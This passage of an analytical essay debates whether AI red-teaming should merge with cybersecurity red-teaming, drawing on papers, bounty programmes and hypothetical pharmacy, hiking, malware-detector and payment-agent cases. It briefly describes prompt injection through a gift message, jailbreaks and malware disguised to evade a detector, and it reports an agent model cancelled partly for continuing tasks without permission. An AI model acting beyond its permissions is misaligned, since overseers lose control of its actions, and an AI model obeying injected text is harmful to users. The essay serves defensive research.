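Readers also can't turn the zeros into rates, because the 69 cybersecurity papers are a sample of papers, not of security engagements. If they were a random sample of engagements, the rule of three would suggest that fewer than about 4% of engagements attacked an AI component.

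In practice, some AI red teams go well beyond prompting. Microsoft's AI Red Team scanned the services behind the video application and exploited conventional software, neither of which appears in any of the 99 AI papers. Ren and colleagues also heard from contractors who worked against a team of defenders, as security red teams often do. These examples can't show how common such work is.

Microsoft's red team mainly tested application security in 2021, then increasingly looked for safety problems, such as harmful content, through 2024. Bullwinkel and colleagues link this wider scope to changes in Microsoft's products, as models gained new abilities and the company began connecting them to other software, starting with Bing Chat.

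The percentages for the early years must rest on few operations. The team had carried out just over 80 between 2021 and October 2024, while DIGIT reports 67 in 2024 alone. If about 50 of those took place by October, only 30 or so remain for the previous three years, and a few unusual projects could have changed a year's percentages considerably. As the share of safety testing grew, the team also continued its older work of looking for stolen data, leaked passwords and ways for an attacker to run code on a company's machines.

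## Should the two kinds of red-teaming be one discipline?

Papers on AI red-teaming and cyber red-teaming rarely cover the same ground, and Sinha and colleagues want to bring the two fields together. In September 2025 they argued that AI red-teaming is a "domain-specific evolution" of cyber red-teaming, which would make it a branch of security work adapted to a new technology. Security teams would take on people who understand models, and AI red teams would take on people who understand networks. The argument has four premises:

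1. Attackers take the easiest way into a system, whether or not it involves AI.
2. Imitating an adversary is what defines red-teaming.
3. AI products increasingly consist of ordinary software around a model.
4. Cybersecurity already has the rules, methods and tools that AI red-teaming lacks.

The premises apply well when someone is attacking the product, but they are less useful when a parent asks the pharmacy assistant an innocent question and gets a dangerous answer.

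### Testing the premises

A thief who wants the pharmacy chain's order records doesn't care whether he gets them by fooling the assistant or by exploiting the missing check in the service behind it. Sinha and colleagues add that parts that are safe individually can be unsafe in combination, and that engineers can build a secure system from insecure parts by adding the right controls. So anyone who tests the app against attackers should test all of it. But the parent isn't attacking the app, and she gets the wrong dose however well the chain has protected everything else.

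The second premise describes security red teams accurately, but using it to argue for a merger nearly assumes the conclusion. It excludes innocent questions, such as the parent's, from red-teaming, so no one in particular would be responsible for them after a merger. Majumdar and colleagues regard red-teaming as an exercise in critical thinking, which would easily include such questions.

The premise is more useful as advice about misuse. Security teams write a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they want, and what resources and methods they have. Sinha and colleagues say AI red-teamers often skip this step. Critics of jailbreak research complain that researchers pursue small gains in attack success rates instead of asking what damage an attack would do.

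The third premise, that AI systems are software, is true, but it doesn't justify the paper's conclusion that they belong to cyber red-teaming. Payroll programs are software too, and checking that they deduct the right tax is not a the job of a security tester. CISA starts from the same premise but puts AI red-teaming under software testing as a whole, which covers accidents as well as attacks. Its example is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software flaws led to several deaths in the 1980s. The machine's operations sometimes ran in the wrong order, a kind of fault that is hard to reproduce and can occur without an attacker. CISA's approach therefore also covers cases like that of the toddler's parent, which involve no attack.

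Cybersecurity's existing institutions are the best reason for a merger. Participants at a CSET workshop acknowledged that AI red-teaming has no established best practices. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers who discover jailbreaks still have no safe and reliable way to tell the companies. They want AI to adopt a disclosure system like the one cybersecurity built decades ago. British officials made a similar comparison in 2025 when they welcomed bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws) for ways around a model's safeguards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

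Some of this borrowing has begun. In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that it would stop prosecuting security researchers who act in good faith, and CyberScoop reports that a bug bounty platform is now trying to get companies to offer similar protection to people who study AI safety.

Tools are a weaker example. Security testers have collections of hacking programs such as Kali Linux and Metasploit, whereas Sinha and colleagues describe most open AI red-teaming tools as poorly maintained research code. Microsoft's PyRIT and NVIDIA's garak are partial exceptions. Better tools would help the pharmacy chain, but it would still need its pharmacist.

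The paper predicts that extending these institutions will be easier, faster and cheaper than building new ones. This is plausible, but the paper gives no cost figures. It also notes that security teams have already adapted to the internet, cloud computing and connected household devices. However, those technologies mostly gave attackers new targets and didn't require security staff to judge, for example, whether an answer to a medical question was true.

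### What the merger's supporters concede

Sinha and colleagues accept that AI can harm people in ways security teams seldom deal with. They mention damage to mental health and describe social and psychological risks as "beyond the scope of typical cybersecurity risks". They advise consulting psychologists or sociologists about such harms, and chemists or virologists about weapons.

This answers much of the criticism, but the advice to consult experts applies only "if the goals of the engagement include socio-technical risks". A pharmacy chain that thinks it is buying a break-in test may never set that goal. Consulting an expert is also different from having one on the team. The pharmacist who recognised the danger of two heart tablets was reading the answers as they came in. A pharmacist consulted later would probably see only the answers that had already worried someone else.

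The paper also considers AI agents that act against their developers' intentions, so that the software itself is the adversary. It compares them to employees who abuse their access, a problem security teams know well. In 2025 Sinha and colleagues thought such agents had so far posed very little risk. A year later OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it carried on with tasks without asking permission. The comparison now looks more useful. A company can limit what an agent may do without first working out why it misbehaves.

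Sinha and colleagues recommend handling flaws that nobody can patch by adapting a distinction from security catalogues, which list general types of weakness separately from flaws in particular products. "The model follows instructions in text it was only meant to read" would be a general type. "A gift message can change the dose in the 3 May version of the pharmacy app" would be a flaw in a particular product, which the chain could fix even though the general weakness would remain. They also recommend allowing more time before publication, involving more of the affected companies, and discouraging designs that depend on a perfectly secure model.

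This is a good idea and works just as well without an attacker. For example, "the model guesses facts about the patient" could be a type of weakness, with the toddler's dose as one case of it.

### The case for keeping them apart

The best argument for keeping the two separate comes from Khlaaf's *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), which predates the proposal to merge them. It distinguishes safety engineers, who try to stop a system from harming people and its surroundings, from security specialists, who protect the system from outside threats. Threat models are built for security work, so they are badly suited to finding harms that a product causes while working as specified.

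For example, in the case of the father who learned about his daughter's contraceptive pill, the designers wanted the assistant to warn customers about dangerous combinations of medicines, and it did. A safety engineer would instead list hazards (conditions that can lead to harm), such as "a reply reveals what someone else in the family takes", and assess the risk of each.

Khlaaf treats a threat as one kind of hazard, so a safety assessment can contain a threat model, with the blackmailer as one entry in a longer list. Sinha and colleagues propose the reverse order, in which security work comes first and social harms are an optional goal. If one discipline has to contain the other, Khlaaf's order suits a product team better, because the list can include both the blackmailer and the daughter.

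Khlaaf's method requires an estimate of how likely a failure is, which Khlaaf acknowledges is an open problem for AI systems. To make the task manageable, Khlaaf borrows a practice from makers of self-driving cars, who specify the conditions in which a car should work, such as motorways in clear weather. The pharmacy chain could similarly specify adults, English and non-prescription medicines, then assess the hazards within those limits. A supplier of a general-purpose base model can't do this for every possible use, so Khlaaf wants a separate assessment for each application.

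Khlaaf also objects to the name "red-teaming" and prefers to call the probing of chatbots "boundary testing" or "stress testing". Khlaaf argues that the name matters because a term borrowed from security can suggest a rigour that the testers have not applied.

CSET made a similar point about the 2023 DEF CON contest, but was more worried that security would be left out. Visitors who prompt a chatbot won't discover that a thief can copy the model, take data through a connected service, or corrupt the material used for training. They also can't test AI systems that don't take questions in ordinary language. CSET therefore wanted the definition of AI red-teaming to include its origins in cybersecurity. After the following year's conference, CSET (2024) concluded that prompting a model and attacking the systems around it need different expertise and can't replace each other. This is a good reason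 to do both, but it doesn't settle whether one department should run them.

Sinha and colleagues say their opponents believe AI is fundamentally different from other software. On this view, AI flaws need their own disclosure centres and bounties, and a security framework would impose the wrong structure at a time of rapid change. The works they cite make a weaker case than this summary suggests.

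For the point about structure they cite Peterson (2025), *AI Red Teaming: Insights from the Front Lines of GenAI Security*, a post by a marketing manager at the security company TrojAI. Peterson calls retrofitting existing security teams for AI "inadequate and potentially dangerous", but the proposed replacement is still a security team. It would consist of security professionals who know AI, data scientists trained in secure development, and people skilled at manipulating models with prompts, and would not include subject experts such as pharmacists.

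To support separate bounties, they cite Bucknall and Trager's *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models* (2023), which is mainly about how much access outside researchers need. It is relevant because an ordinary visitor can find many flaws in a website, while some research on a model requires access that ordinary users don't have. Rethink Priorities' *AI Safety Bounties* suggests letting trusted testers temporarily inspect a model's internal activity or retrain it. The need for such access would justify different rules for AI bounties, but not necessarily a different profession.

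Sinha and colleagues respond to the opposing view by saying that even if the systems differ in kind, their vulnerabilities don't, because an attacker will use whichever vulnerability is easiest to exploit. This answers people who want separate teams for two kinds of attack, but not Khlaaf, who is concerned with harm that occurs without an attack.

### Where should a report go?

The dispute has practical consequences for anyone who wants to report a fault. In security, a vulnerability is a weakness that someone can exploit to expose information, tamper with a system or stop it working. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) points out that many complaints about AI, such as bias against a group of users, don't fit this definition.

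People also expect models to make some mistakes. A report that one spam message reached an inbox is of little use, and even thousands of such messages may only call for new training data. A simple method for getting messages past the filter is worth reporting. In cases between these, the reporter may need statistics, and the company can reject a valid report by citing figures that outsiders can't check.

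Cattell and colleagues propose that developers publish what a model is for and what it should not do. Unexpected behaviour outside those limits would count as a flaw, and an independent panel would settle disputes. If the pharmacy chain had promised never to reveal one relative's medicines to another, the father's transcript would be clear evidence of a flaw. Without that promise, the chain could argue that the assistant had given sound medical advice.

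Google separates reports by the kind of repair they need. In *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) announced a single reward scheme for security flaws and abuse, but asked people to report harmful content through the feedback function in each product. That function records the model version and the user's context, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose a problem and retrain the model. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the top reward is for attacks that change a victim's account or data, and the scheme excludes jailbreaks.

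A feedback button is little use to the toddler's parent, who may not notice that the dose is wrong.

OpenAI (2026) opened a second bounty in March for safety problems that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities. Staff from the safety and security programmes sort the reports together and can pass them between the two programmes. General jailbreaks are again out of scope. For problems outside its listed categories, OpenAI looks for a direct path to harm and a discrete fix, which favours faults that resemble security flaws. The father's case might not qualify, since the pharmacy's designers had three possible remedies and each had a drawback.

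A shared form may remove part of the disagreement. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. The systems requested from 7 to 53 pieces of information, only three accepted anonymous reports, and researchers who found a flaw affecting several companies often had to fill in several forms. The new form accepts any kind of flaw and has six required fields. Near the start, reporters state whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it. Their answers decide which questions follow and help determine who should receive the report.

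Sinha and colleagues cite an earlier paper led by Longpre as an example of the call for separate disclosure centres. Yet two of the people behind FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues' reporting form, work at the Software Engineering Institute, as do Sinha and Grimes. This suggests that a shared form is easier to agree on than a shared discipline. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether their form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

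### Three test cases

Suppose a walking club offers a free chatbot that describes local paths. It has no accounts, payments or personal data, and nobody would gain anything by attacking it. After a week of rain, a walker asks whether she can cross the river at the ford. The chatbot relies on summer guidebooks and tells her the water is ankle-deep.

Sinha and colleagues advise teams to rank vulnerabilities by risk and by how likely someone is to exploit them. Nobody will exploit this vulnerability, so a security team following the advice literally would put it last. The team might send an engineer for a day to check that vandals couldn't alter the club's website. A separate product team would have a local guide question the chatbot about winter conditions. The merged team might also consult the guide, but only if the club had already asked about harm to walkers.

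A security bounty program would probably reject a report about the ford, while a product team would want the walker's question, the chatbot's answer and the weather that day. The fix would be the same whoever found the problem. The chatbot could show the current river level or decline to say whether the ford is safe. The two sides disagree about whether anyone would look for the problem, so their dispute is not only about terminology.

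A malware detector might scan the files on a company's computers and give each a score, which other software uses to block malicious files without anyone reading the scores. A team that only knows how to prompt chatbots couldn't use that skill here, because the detector doesn't take prompts, but security testers with some knowledge of machine learning could try disguising a malicious file until the detector let it through.

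Their report would have somewhere to go, though it would not always fit an existing category. Cattell and colleagues recount that when researchers found a weakness in the Cylance malware detector, the coordination centre CERT issued a notice, but the flaw never got an entry in the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities. A similar flaw in a Proofpoint system did get an entry, and the fix included revealing less information to outsiders. The security team could handle nearly all of this.

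The detector's mistakes can still harm people. If it blocks the program that prints a pharmacy's labels, patients may go home without instructions. Someone has to test for false alarms, but CISA would point out that this is a familiar job for software testers. A supporter of separation could let the security team lead here and lose very little.

The last product is an agent that can pay bills. Its user types, "Pay Sam for the plumbing." Her plumber and her nephew are both in her contacts as Sam, and the agent pays the nephew. There is no attacker, but a fraudster who added another Sam to her contacts could exploit the same weakness.

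A security team would ask who can add a contact and how much the agent can spend. A product team would find out how often people give ambiguous instructions and whether the agent asks which Sam they mean. Both would probably recommend showing the full name and account before the agent sends any money. The designer should also check that people still read these details after many payments, since approving payments without reading them would also help the fraudster.

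Either version could be reported to OpenAI's safety bounty if the agent were an OpenAI product and the report showed plausible and material harm. The teams would still judge failure rates differently. OpenAI accepts a report of a hijacked agent only if the attack works at least half the time, but a designer would worry if one ordinary payment in a thousand went to the wrong person.

For this agent, whether the two kinds of red-teaming are one discipline is mostly a question of naming. A cyber red team with a designer and a product red team with a security engineer could run the same tests and recommend the same repair. The name matters when the company says that a red team has tested the agent, because customers can't tell from that whether anyone tried it with two people named Sam.
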